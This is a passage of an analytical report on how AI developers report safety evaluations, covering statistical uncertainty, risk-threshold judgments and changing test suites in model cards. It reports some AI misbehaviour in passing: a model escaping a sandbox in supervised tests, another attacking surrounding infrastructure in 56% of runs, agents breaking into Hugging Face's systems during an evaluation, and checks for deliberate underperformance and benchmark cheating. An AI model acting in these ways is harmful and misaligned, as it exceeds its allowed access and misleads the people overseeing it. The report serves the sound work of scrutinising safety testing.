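The 299 in the table comes from the same formula as the rule of three, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The last row would suit a regulator who starts with even odds that a model is safe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. Kaur argues that for the rarest harms, developers should stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

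The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and anyone can check it, but the conclusions depend more on the assumptions. Kaur assumes that trials are approximately independent, so a test with related prompts needs more of them. Kaur also assumes that the scoring rule stays fixed. A stricter rule that also counted borderline responses as harmful would record more failures, and a smaller test could then measure their rate. The harm rates are assumed rather than measured, and the result also depends on the comparison model. For a model with a harm rate of 0.001, 520 prompts without a failure give a ratio of 0.59 when the comparison is a model that never fails instead of one that fails half as often.

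Kaur's most surprising claim is that, at a 1% failure rate with 520 prompts, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. A model with that rate would fail about five times on average, and one with half that rate between two and three times, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate. The claim compares two reassuring results and doesn't mean that a clean test can outweigh a demonstrated failure.

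The same formula applies to skilled attempts to break a model, using the attackers' chances of success against an unsafe model and a safe one instead of the harm rates. If attackers would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% against a safe one, one failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send, because they learn from each response. To estimate the 90%, a developer has to try the same attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability, which Kaur calls a positive control. Developers often have such models, but Kaur writes that almost none report how often attacks on them succeed.

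Kaur turns all this into a reporting template with 22 fields. A developer would fill it in for each category of harm before relying on a clean result. The fields include:

- the unit of a trial, the exact number of trials and the exact number of failures
- the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between related trials
- an upper bound on the failure rate, with and without an adjustment for that correlation
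- the attack's success rates against unsafe and safe models, and the resulting likelihood ratio
- the strongest claim that the test can support

Kaur says that none of the fields requires data a laboratory doesn't already have. That is true of the counts but doubtful for some other fields. Kaur concedes elsewhere that the success rate against a safe model is hard to estimate, and comparing test prompts with real attacks would require a collection of attack traffic, which Kaur could not find. A regulator could reasonably ask for the counts and the upper bound now and treat the remaining fields as a longer-term aim. The preprint comes from APIsec Research Labs, which is part of a security company and so has some commercial interest in the stronger testing the preprint favors.

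### Statistical reporting in recent cards

McCaslin and colleagues' checklist includes a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs. Ghosh and colleagues would also have developers state which sources of variation they considered and which they left out. Few documents seem to provide all of this. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials for a harm rate. None of the disclosures described how far the trials depended on one another. The nine include the old Claude 2 card, so the review is a poor guide to practice in late 2026.

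Results from recent releases vary widely in how useful they are to readers. The table draws on the Astra card, the summary of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card and published accounts of other releases. The biology row comes from a trial in which, according to the card as quoted by thezvi, most participants said the task could not be done in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. The GPT-6 Cyber row comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), and the Gemini 4 Carbon row comes from the same site's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026).

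| Developer and test | Result | Number of items given | 95% Wilson interval a reader can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.2, finding known flaws | 89.6% | 1,829 | 88% to 91% |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.2, reaching outside the sandbox | 3.1% | More than 1,800 | About 2% to 4% |
| Anthropic: Mythos 5.2, biology trial | 13 participants | 16 | 57% to 93% |
| Anthropic: Opus 5.5, election integrity | "Within the margin of error" of Opus 5 | None in the summary | None |
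| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, weapons know-how | 63% | 60 | 51% to 74% |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Cyber, leaving an off-limits service alone | 100% with safety instructions | None in the article | None |
| Google: Gemini 4 Carbon, hidden malicious instructions | Resisted every attack | None in the article | None |

The full documents may give counts, numbers of runs and uncertainty intervals that the summary and the news articles leave out. Readers can quickly work out a rough interval from a count, but it will be too narrow if the items are related. For example, the 16 people in the biology trial worked in teams, so teammates' opinions may not be independent.

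The hardest results to use are those that show no failures and don't give the number of tests. GPT-6 Cyber left the off-limits service alone in 99.93% of tests without the safety instructions and in 100% with them. If these are simple shares of all tests, the first figure requires at least 1,334 tests, because one failure in fewer tests would round to a lower percentage. With 1,334 tests in each condition, there would be one failure without the instructions and none with them, which is no evidence that the instructions helped. With 10,000 in each, there would be about seven failures without them and none with them, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

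The result for Carbon has the same ambiguity. Google's earlier model, Argon, failed on 0.7% of the attacks, which could mean one in 134 or seven in 1,000. If Carbon was tested on 134 attacks and failed on none, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 2.2%, three times Argon's measured rate.

Vague wording can cause similar trouble even when the developer has done the calculation. In its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic describes the election integrity results as slightly lower than those of Opus 5 but within the margin of error. In the same paragraph, it describes the model's rate of harmless responses as slightly lower without mentioning a margin. Readers of the summary cannot tell whether Anthropic considers the second decline real, or how large a decline the margin for the election results could hide.

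## How test scores become judgments about risk thresholds

A test score describes how a model did on a set of tasks, while a risk threshold concerns harm that someone could do with the model or that the model could do by itself. Developers need several steps of argument to get from a score to a judgment about a threshold, and outsiders can check that judgment only if they can follow those steps. Samadi (2026) argues in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that a public document can leave out a great deal as long as readers can still trace how a result led to a threshold judgment and how that judgment led to a claim about the remaining risk.

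### The steps from a score to a decision

A complete account would cover:

- the threat model, meaning who might cause harm and by what route
- the capability that would make this much easier
- a test of that capability
- the score that would show that the model has the capability or lacks it
- other evidence, such as trials with human participants
- the decision
- who made it

OpenAI covers most of these for biology in its GPT-6 Astra card. Its High threshold concerns novices who want to create a known biological threat. OpenAI hypothesizes that lack of laboratory skill is one of the main things holding them back, so it uses four tests of troubleshooting and practical know-how. The Critical threshold concerns, among other things, helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI assesses this with four tests of how well a model predicts the behavior of proteins and viruses.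 Each of the eight tests has an "indicative threshold". Scores in parentheses count refusals as correct.

| Test | Level | Indicative threshold | Basis for the threshold | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | High | 31% | About the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 56% (63%) |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | High | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41% (45%) |
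| Tacit knowledge | High | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 63% (90%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | High | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | 48% (63%) |
| Assembly of virus shells | Critical | 0.600 | Internal and external expert guidance | 0.528 |
| Effects of protein mutations | Critical | 0.60 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts | 0.40 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | Critical | 0.75 | The same | 0.45 |
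| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | Critical | 9.40 | The same, plus a statistical baseline | 12.58 |

OpenAI treats Astra as High but not Critical because it passed three of the four High thresholds and none of the Critical ones.

Because OpenAI published the thresholds and their origins, readers can dispute them. Three of the High tests require a model to match roughly the 80th percentile of experts. But a novice might benefit greatly from a model that is only as good as an average expert, and the average expert scored 22.1% on the virology test. OpenAI also gives no rule for combining results. It treated three passes out of four as enough for High and no passes as too few for Critical, but readers can't tell how it would judge one or two passes. Two of the three passes came from tests that OpenAI suspects are saturated, and the company says laboratory studies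 could still change its conclusion.

The Critical thresholds are more tentative. OpenAI says that choosing a number was difficult for three of them, and it expects to revise its methods and thresholds as it learns more. It started work on replacing its older tests before it began testing Astra, but in describing the new tests it doesn't say when the thresholds were set. Readers therefore can't tell whether the experts settled on 0.60 and 0.75 before anyone had seen Astra's scores.

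Even inside the company, test scores alone don't determine whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. According to Samadi, OpenAI's staff compile the results for an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the company's framework calls for "holistic judgement" of all the evidence. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer determined which safeguards were appropriate for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Even when a developer fixes its thresholds in advance, the final rating can leave out important detail. OpenAI registered its thresholds for GPT-4o's persuasion tests before running the tests. The model was rated low-risk in voice and only "marginally" medium-risk in text, but OpenAI's scorecard gave it a single rating of Medium. Samadi points out that readers are more likely to remember the label than the qualification.

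### What the 2025 reports left out

In spring 2025, readers had much less information with which to challenge companies' conclusions. Reed and colleagues found that no company said concretely what results would have changed its conclusion about biology, and the same was true of cybersecurity. In both areas, companies often judged the risk acceptable despite strong scores.

OpenAI reported that o3 was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats but had not reached the High threshold. It gave results from four biology tests. One was nearly saturated, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. Taken at face value, these results suggest that o3 could already help novices create such threats. OpenAI may have had good reasons for concluding otherwise, but it didn't explain them.

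Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet help consistently or fully with the hardest stages of making a weapon. The company mentioned open-ended red-teaming but published results only from six multiple-choice tests. Readers couldn't tell whether it thought the model was weaker than an expert or that a model stronger than an expert would still be safe.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that Claude Sonnet 4 remained below the threshold. It gave numerical cut-offs for many tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones the decision depended on. Critics thought the cut-offs for a trial with human participants and for the bioweapons questions were absurdly high. Anthropic also noted repeatedly that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. That is weak evidence that Sonnet 4 is safe, because a model can be less capable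 than a dangerous model and still be dangerous.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote that its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to count as dangerous. Yet its Deep Research system solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI never said what share would have been enough. Anthropic called simulated network attacks a key indicator of catastrophic risk, but reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three of its simulated networks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already succeeded on two of the three, so Opus 4 must have done well, and Anthropic's reasons for ruling out a dangerous capability were unclear. Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible, though it gave no threshold either.

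One defense of these conclusions is that the tests of the time were mostly short and self-contained. They didn't require a model to keep track of a large project or learn from weeks of work, so a model could beat experts on them and still be of limited use in a real attack. That would make it reasonable to demand very high scores. But a developer that reasoned this way needed to say so, because the argument implies that the tests were poor measures of danger. The argument also fits poorly with Anthropic's decision to treat Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differently.

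Critics also expected companies to choose their safeguards and release dates largely for reasons other than test results, even if the tests were good, and they saw little sign that governments were relying on the results. One reply was that this argument is circular, since somebody first has to decide what counts as a good test. A stronger reply is OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026, when a test led the company to change its plans.

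### When a developer can't rule a capability out

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, or because safeguards would contain that capability if the model had it. Until about spring 2025, the major developers relied on the first argument. By late summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their most capable models might be able to help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. They then relied on the second argument.

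Developers word these statements carefully. OpenAI is "treating" Astra as High in biology, and Anthropic "treats" Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Both companies commit to acting as if the model had the capability, without claiming to have proved that it does. This requires much less evidence than ruling the capability out. A developer only has to concede that its tests no longer show that the capability is absent, which a saturated test can't show. If the model turns out to be harmless, the main downside is that customers faced unnecessary refusals.

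The developer then has to prove mainly that its safeguards work, and a mistake there is much more dangerous. It needs to show that its filters work in every product that gives access to the model and that attackers can't get around them. It also needs to show that nobody can steal the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without filters.

In 2025 the evidence for these claims was uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic outlined how their filters worked and published reasonable evidence that the filters were hard to evade. Google DeepMind's report had almost no information about its safeguards. xAI announced that it had deployed "filters" against biological and chemical weapons but didn't explain what they were.

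Claims that model weights are protected from theft are especially hard for outsiders to assess because there is no benchmark score. The standard can also change. Shortly before Anthropic had to meet its security standard in 2025, it added an exclusion for insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. That exclusion probably covers many employees. A reader who saw only the announcement that Anthropic had met the standard could easily have missed the change.

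Capability tests still matter under this approach because the frameworks have higher levels. Developers no longer claim that their best models can't help a novice make a known weapon, but they do claim that those models can't do enough to help an expert make a new one. That claim is a traditional rule-out, and it depends on newer tests that are harder to calibrate, such as the four OpenAI used for the Critical level.

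### Astra and the Critical threshold in cybersecurity

OpenAI's two conditions for Critical cybersecurity capability were public before it made a final decision on Astra. A model has to meet only one of them. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

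OpenAI set out both conditions in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) and announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had concluded this the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal test results. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules and began monitoring the model during training and testing as well as in use.

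After more testing, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that Astra met the threshold. The published evidence included several new kinds of test. Astra might have memorized the flaws in ExploitBench, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra took control of the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also tested the models on software like that used to contain AI agents, where Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one.

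In tests supervised by OpenAI's experts, Astra escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also found several previously unknown flaws in an operating system and used them to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI reports that in outside testing by Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included some that involved previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

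OpenAI had to use judgment to reach a Critical rating from this evidence. Its descriptions of the cyber tests don't include indicative thresholds like those in biology, and the conditions for the rating don't define how many systems are "many" or how much protection makes a target "hardened". OpenAI reported that test runs by its own experts successfully attacked one browser and one operating system, but it withheld the product names because the flaws might still be unfixed. Irregular's negative result counts against the rating, unless Irregular used a stricter definition of a hardened target. OpenAI didn't specify which of the two conditions Astra met, although its explanation of the rating closely resembles the first.

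On a strict reading, the published evidence may not meet that condition. OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious rating, which was sensible because a working attack is strong evidence of ability no matter how good the elicitation was. But even though the criterion was fixed beforehand, a less cautious company could have stressed the words "many" and "all severity levels" and rated the model High based on the same results.

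The rating then required OpenAI to decide whether its safeguards were good enough for release. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard even more open to interpretation. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI also set traps in a simulated hacking test to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their task. Sol attacked it in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

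These are large improvements over Sol, but they don't show that the remaining risk is small. Attackers would look for requests like the 8.5% that Astra did not refuse. OpenAI's other layers of protection, such as classifiers and account monitoring, should stop some of those, but its announcement doesn't estimate how often an attack would get past every layer. An internal report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision to release the model, but outsiders have only a summary of it, in the card's section on safeguards.

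Astra is also evidence that tests affect decisions. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, and at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Test results were only part of the reason, since OpenAI had already paused some training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. But Astra had not been involved in that attack, and OpenAI restricted it because of what its tests found.

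### Claude Opus 5.5, weapons and AI research

Anthropic based its judgment about Claude Opus 5.5 and biological weapons largely on a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. According to the card's summary, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests. It also had not improved on several of the weaknesses that, in Anthropic's view, had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. These weaknesses limit how far the model could replace scarce human experts. Anthropic therefore treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

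Comparisons like this save work and are often sound. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi found the same reasoning sensible when Anthropic applied it to that model in July. But the conclusion can't be more certain than the judgment about the first model in the chain, and in June Anthropic had described its finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 as much less clear than for earlier models. Small improvements can also add up. If ten successive models were each 5% better than the one before, every comparison would show a modest difference, but the last model would be 63% better than the original model.

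A list of disqualifying weaknesses is a better reference point, because a model that overcame them would require a new argument. The summary for Opus 5.5 doesn't include the weaknesses or how many of them a model would have to overcome. According to thezvi, Anthropic considered Opus 5 weaker than Mythos in biology because Opus 5 spent effort on unproductive checks of its own work, and because it misjudged the scope of tasks and produced needlessly elaborate solutions. A skilled user might be able to correct for both problems, so readers need to know whether Anthropic tested that.

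The rating also doesn't determine the safeguards, so outsiders can't infer them from it. Anthropic placed Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 at the same level for chemical and biological weapons. But thezvi's review indicates that Opus 5 had lighter biological filters than Fable 5, while Opus 5.5 has the same expanded safeguards as Fable 5.

For AI research, Anthropic considered whether Opus 5.5 could substitute for its research scientists and engineers, and concluded that the model "remains far from" doing so. It also considered whether AI had made the company's development work much faster, and reported that internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration."

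The second criterion contains a number, but Anthropic still needs judgment to apply it, because it has to estimate how fast the work would have gone without AI. Suppose progress became 2.4 times as fast. If extra staff and computing power accounted for a factor of 1.5, AI's share would be a factor of 1.6, below the threshold. If they accounted for only 1.2, it would be 2.0. The measure is also slow to register a change because the speed-up must be "sustained". A speed-up that began when staff first used Opus 5.5 could hardly count as sustained by the time Anthropic released the model.

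In its own test of Opus 5.5, METR (2026) looked separately for evidence on whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development and on whether using the finished model would do so. METR had access for ten business days and used five tasks. Anthropic's summary describes the outside findings as "consistent with" its determination, but METR says its work was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's description is accurate but incomplete, and a reader could easily take it to mean that METR had confirmed the threshold judgment.

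Anthropic set both criteria shortly before the card came out. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons among the changes since the previous report. Mythos 5 in June and Opus 5.5 in September may therefore have faced different criteria.

### Staff opinion in place of scores

Anthropic was already having difficulty measuring AI research ability before Opus 5.5. By Claude Opus 4.5, most of its tests in this area were saturated, and it relied on a survey of employees. The model would stay below the threshold if most respondents thought it couldn't do a junior researcher's job and most thought it made them less than three times as productive.

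Under that rule, the result would be the same even if nine out of 20 employees said the model could replace a junior researcher. Even five out of 20 would be a serious warning, since the respondents do the work themselves and have used the model. The survey would also be more informative if readers knew the exact questions and how long the respondents had worked with the model. They probably need at least a week or two to discover what it can do on long projects.

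Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.5 was probably right, but the system card alone left much more room for doubt. Outsiders who agreed with the conclusion had to rely partly on evidence from elsewhere, such as METR's measurements of how long a task AI models can complete, and on an assumption that the model was not a large step up from its predecessors.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, approved of Anthropic's decision to release that model in February 2026 but thought that its process for making such decisions was "breaking down". In the July review of Opus 5, thezvi complained that the tests of autonomy were fully saturated, that Anthropic was "going on vibes", and that there was no sign of a fix.

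### Making expert judgment open to challenge

Expert judgment has advantages over fixed cut-offs when tests of the same capability give conflicting results, as Astra's biology tests did. A rule that required a model to pass all four High tests before it counted as High would have cleared Astra because it did not pass ProtocolQA, even though its virology score was well above the threshold. A rule that counted any single pass would have been much more cautious, but one faulty test could trigger it. Experts can look at why the results differ and decide which test is more informative.

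Experts can also notice when a score doesn't make sense. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of deliberate underperformance, and researchers reviewed the suspicious ones. They found no explicit cases, though Anthropic conceded that subtle ones could have gone undetected. thezvi suggests comparing a model's dangerous abilities with related harmless ones. If a model were excellent at ordinary biology but strangely poor on weapons questions, someone should ask why, even though the model would pass a cut-off based on the weapons test alone.

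Numerical thresholds also depend on judgment, because somebody has to choose the number. OpenAI set several of its Critical thresholds partly by surveying 14 experts. The main advantage of a number is that the experts can commit to it before they know the result. Anthropic gives up some of this advantage. As Samadi describes its policy, the company acknowledges that it can't yet specify in advance exactly which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it requires a strong argument for safety instead.

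Outsiders can challenge a developer's argument if the developer separates its parts. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic breaks its case about misaligned models into numbered claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behavior everywhere and that the company doesn't know about. Four subsidiary claims support it, drawing on earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the training of the current models, and the alignment assessment. In each, Anthropic calls the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" if they are largely independent. But if a model's ability to recognize tests could mislead researchers in several of these areas at once, the combined case is weaker than it looks. A critic can make this objection without secret data, because Anthropic has shown which claims its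 conclusion depends on.

Developers could do the same for threshold judgments. Before the final round of testing, a developer could publish a dated statement of which results would lead it to each conclusion, including what it would do if the tests disagreed. It could depart from that plan if it explained why. Afterward, it could identify the two or three pieces of evidence that mattered most and give the strongest case for the opposite conclusion. If it surveyed staff or experts, it could publish the questions and the full spread of answers, because an 11-to-9 vote supports a decision much less strongly than a unanimous one. It could also disclose whether any of its advisers disagreed, which OpenAI's two posts on Astra's rating don't mention.

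In one of its tests of AI self-improvement, OpenAI asked Astra to find and fix 41 real bugs from the company's own research. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 bugs, which OpenAI wrote was below its indicative threshold for High. The description of the test doesn't include the threshold, so a reader who has only that description can't tell whether Astra fell short by one bug or by all nine it failed to solve.

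## How the set of tests changes from one report to the next

Developers keep changing their tests, so a regulator can't rely on comparing the latest system card with earlier ones to find out whether a developer's models are becoming more dangerous. Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, listed six biology evaluations. Its card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November of that year, listed ten, and only three were clearly the same.

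### Good reasons for a change, and what they can hide

A test needs replacing once models saturate it. Anthropic used a task from METR to help rule out that its models could do software work that takes people two to eight hours. The model had to write a program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file, and the limit was a 20% success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 30 attempts (13%), but Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 (33%). Anthropic therefore declared in its Claude 4 card that the task was saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out.

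Contamination raises scores because a model has seen the answers in training or can look them up. In the same card, Anthropic reported that models could do very well on some new computational biology tasks by recalling or searching for published work, although the tasks were meant to test the analysis of novel pathogens. Faulty questions usually lower scores, because the answer key marks correct answers wrong. They are more dangerous than contamination for a rule-out result, since they make the model look less capable than it is.

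Developers also add tests for new risks. Companies that make DNA to order increasingly screen requests for dangerous sequences, so Anthropic added a SecureBio test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening and still assemble into a virus.

Any of these changes can hide a deterioration, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a model refused 95% of harmful requests on an old test, and its successor refuses 96% on a new one. The successor will look slightly better to readers, but it is worse if the old model would have refused 99% on the new test. Making a test of dangerous capabilities harder has a similar effect. A model that scores 30% on the harder test may look further from danger than a predecessor that scored 90% on the easier one, even if the new model is more capable.

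### Running old and new tests side by side

Readers need to know that a test changed and why, and they need at least one model's results on both versions. Without those results, they can't tell whether a change in scores comes from the model or the test.

Anthropic provided such a link when it added a set of AI research tasks for Claude 4 and also ran them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been run on the older tests. The older model scored 0.440, ahead of Sonnet 4 at 0.365 and Opus 4 at 0.355. All three were well below the limit of 0.6, so Opus 4's score alone would have looked reassuring. It looks odd next to the older model's score because Opus 4 did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on most other tests of research and software engineering. Anthropic was still investigating, but suggested that it had tuned the prompts and settings mainly for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A regulator should therefore give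 Opus 4's score less weight.

Anthropic was similarly careful with another added test, SecureBio's "creative biology" questions. Opus 4 scored 0.45 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.41, a difference within the margins of error. There were no human scores yet, and Anthropic warned that comparing each model only with the last can have a "frog-boiling effect", where gradual change hides that a threshold has been crossed. It did not treat the result as strong evidence that the capability was absent.

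Corrected scores also need to be published alongside the old score and the reason for the change. Anthropic did this in March 2026, when it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's result on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, from 74.72% to 74.01%. An improved check for cheating had found nine more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic also disclosed that it had rechecked only the best-scoring of its single-agent set-ups, so the others had faced a more lenient check.

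A general notice that tests have changed is less useful. For Opus 4.1, Anthropic announced that it had extended its tests of harmful and harmless requests to more policy areas and refreshed a small number of prompts. Readers can't compare the results with Opus 4's unless they also know whether Opus 4 was tested on the new prompts. In November 2026 Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, said that the company had tested its 5.2 models for longer and with more evaluations, including new types, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The extra testing is welcome, but her statement doesn't identify the new tests or any that they replaced.

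### Anthropic's tests from Claude 4 to Mythos 5.2

Comparing the contents lists of successive cards is the quickest way to spot a dropped test, although the lists don't include the reasons for dropping it. The table tracks Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity tests, starting with the changes between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4. The Opus 4.8 row is based on *Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of that model's card, and the last row is based on Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026).

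| Card | Test | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology** | | | |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | LAB-Bench | Kept | None, despite an earlier verdict that it was no longer valid |
| Claude 4 | Virology Capabilities Test | Kept, with a new threshold | SecureBio had published an average score for experts |
| Claude 4 | DNA screening, creative biology, computational biology | Added | Explained test by test |
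| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Bioweapons questions; trial of planning to acquire a weapon | No longer listed | None in the contents list |
| Opus 4.5 | Bioinformatics tests; a new virology trial with human participants | Added | None in the contents list |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Automated tests | Regrouped under CB-1 and CB-2 | A new version of the company's safety framework |
| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Some manual tests | Skipped | Mythos was more capable |
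| **Cybersecurity** | | | |
| Claude 4, May 2025 | Hacking challenges | More challenges; new time estimates for each difficulty level | None for the new estimates |
| Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | Simulated attacks on networks, using a special hacking toolkit | No longer listed | None in the contents list |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking challenges by category | No longer listed, apart from the public Cybench set | None in the contents list |
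| Mythos Preview | CyberGym and Firefox 147 | Added | None in the contents list |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and ExploitGym | Named in the summary alongside Firefox 147 | None in the summary |
| Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | CVE Rediscovery | Used for the headline result | None in Mediasat's account |

Anthropic probably no longer needed some of the tests it dropped. The bioweapons questions and the acquisition trial helped it decide whether a model could help people with basic training make a weapon. Once the company protected its strongest models as if they could give that help, it had less use for either test. It had also complained that human grading made the bioweapons questions unreliable.

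The loss of the simulated network attacks is more troubling because Anthropic had called them a key indicator of catastrophic risk. The contents list of the Sonnet 4.6 card doesn't include them. Anthropic hadn't run them on Sonnet 4 either, so it may have reserved them for its larger models. If so, one sentence in the card would be enough to tell readers that the tests were left out because of the model's size.

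Altered tests are harder to spot than dropped ones because the name stays the same. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, Anthropic estimated that a medium hacking challenge would take a person 3 to 5 hours. In the Claude 4 card, it estimated 1.5 to 4 hours for a medium challenge and called its estimates very rough. Solving a medium challenge therefore suggests less skill in the second card than in the first.

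The number of challenges also changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones. In the next card, Opus 4's results add up to 23 of 29 easy challenges and 5 of 15 medium ones across all categories. If Anthropic kept all the old challenges and added new ones, Opus 4 must have solved at least 17 of the original 23 easy challenges, a clear gain. But it may have solved only three of the original 13 medium ones, one fewer than the older model. Opus 4 also had 30 attempts at each challenge, while the older model had as few as five at some. A list of the challenges common to both cards would have shown how much Opus 4 had improved.

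A model's reported score can change from one report to the next. Anthropic first reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat experts on 17 of the 33 bioweapons questions, then gave its score as 18 in the Claude 4 card. Both Claude 4 models scored 17, which Anthropic described as slightly lower than earlier versions, but this matched the score first reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A difference of one question hardly matters on a test this unreliable, but the changed figure shows why developers should say when they have rescored an old result.

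### The LAB-Bench case

LAB-Bench is a public multiple-choice benchmark of biology skills. Anthropic used four parts of it, which test whether a model can interpret figures, find errors in laboratory protocols, work with DNA and protein sequences, and plan gene cloning. After testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company called the benchmark saturated for judging risk levels and wrote that it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation".

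A few months later, the Claude 4 card included LAB-Bench again without mentioning that verdict. Anthropic's threshold was human-level performance on all four parts, so a model that beats people at protocols, sequences and cloning still falls below it if it is worse than they are at interpreting figures. Opus 4 matched or beat people on the first three parts but was well below them on figures. Anthropic also ran the test without search or bioinformatics tools.

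The omission mattered most for Sonnet 4, which Anthropic judged to be below its threshold for dangerous biological capability. Sonnet 4 was "nearing the human baseline" on LAB-Bench. A regulator who read only the May card could have taken this result as further evidence that the model was safe, without knowing that Anthropic had already rejected the test for this purpose.

In Anthropic's defense, it described LAB-Bench in the Claude 4 card as a way to track progress, and did not claim that its decision depended on the result. The benchmark may also be a poor guide to weapons risk. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, from Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, points out that LAB-Bench was not designed to measure dangerous biological abilities. Its protocol questions, for example, were made by inserting artificial errors into public protocols. Epoch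 AI's researchers consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative.

Anthropic labeled two other tests in the Claude 4 card as saturated, including the virology test, and could easily have labeled LAB-Bench the same way. LAB-Bench was still listed among the biology risk tests for Opus 4.5. In the contents list of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card, only the part of LAB-Bench on figures appears by name, among the general capability benchmarks.

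### How Google's assessments changed

Google has mostly changed its reports by adding to them. It has also changed its *critical capability levels*, the risk thresholds in its safety framework against which it judges results. Google DeepMind (2025) explained this change in a post on the framework that it updated the following April.

| Date | Change | Consequence for comparing reports |
|---|---|---|
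| September 2025 | Sharper definitions of critical capability levels | Verdicts before and after may use different definitions |
| November 2025 | Promise, in the Gemini 3 Pro report, to evaluate more paths to harm | Later results may have no earlier counterpart |
| April 2026 | "Tracked capability levels" added in some domains | Google may judge a new model against a level that didn't exist for Gemini 3 Pro |
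| September 2026 | Three assessments added for Gemini 4 Argon | No earlier results of the same kind |

The new assessments for Argon cover how far AI has automated Google DeepMind's own research, the risk of losing control of its models, and the models' tendency to behave as intended. Google said it added them because capabilities are advancing quickly and managing the risks requires more transparency. Mowshowitz, in his review for thezvi, found Google's table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing". Readers who don't know which level applies will struggle to tell whether a new verdict reflects a more capable model or a new definition.

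### The SWE-bench retirements

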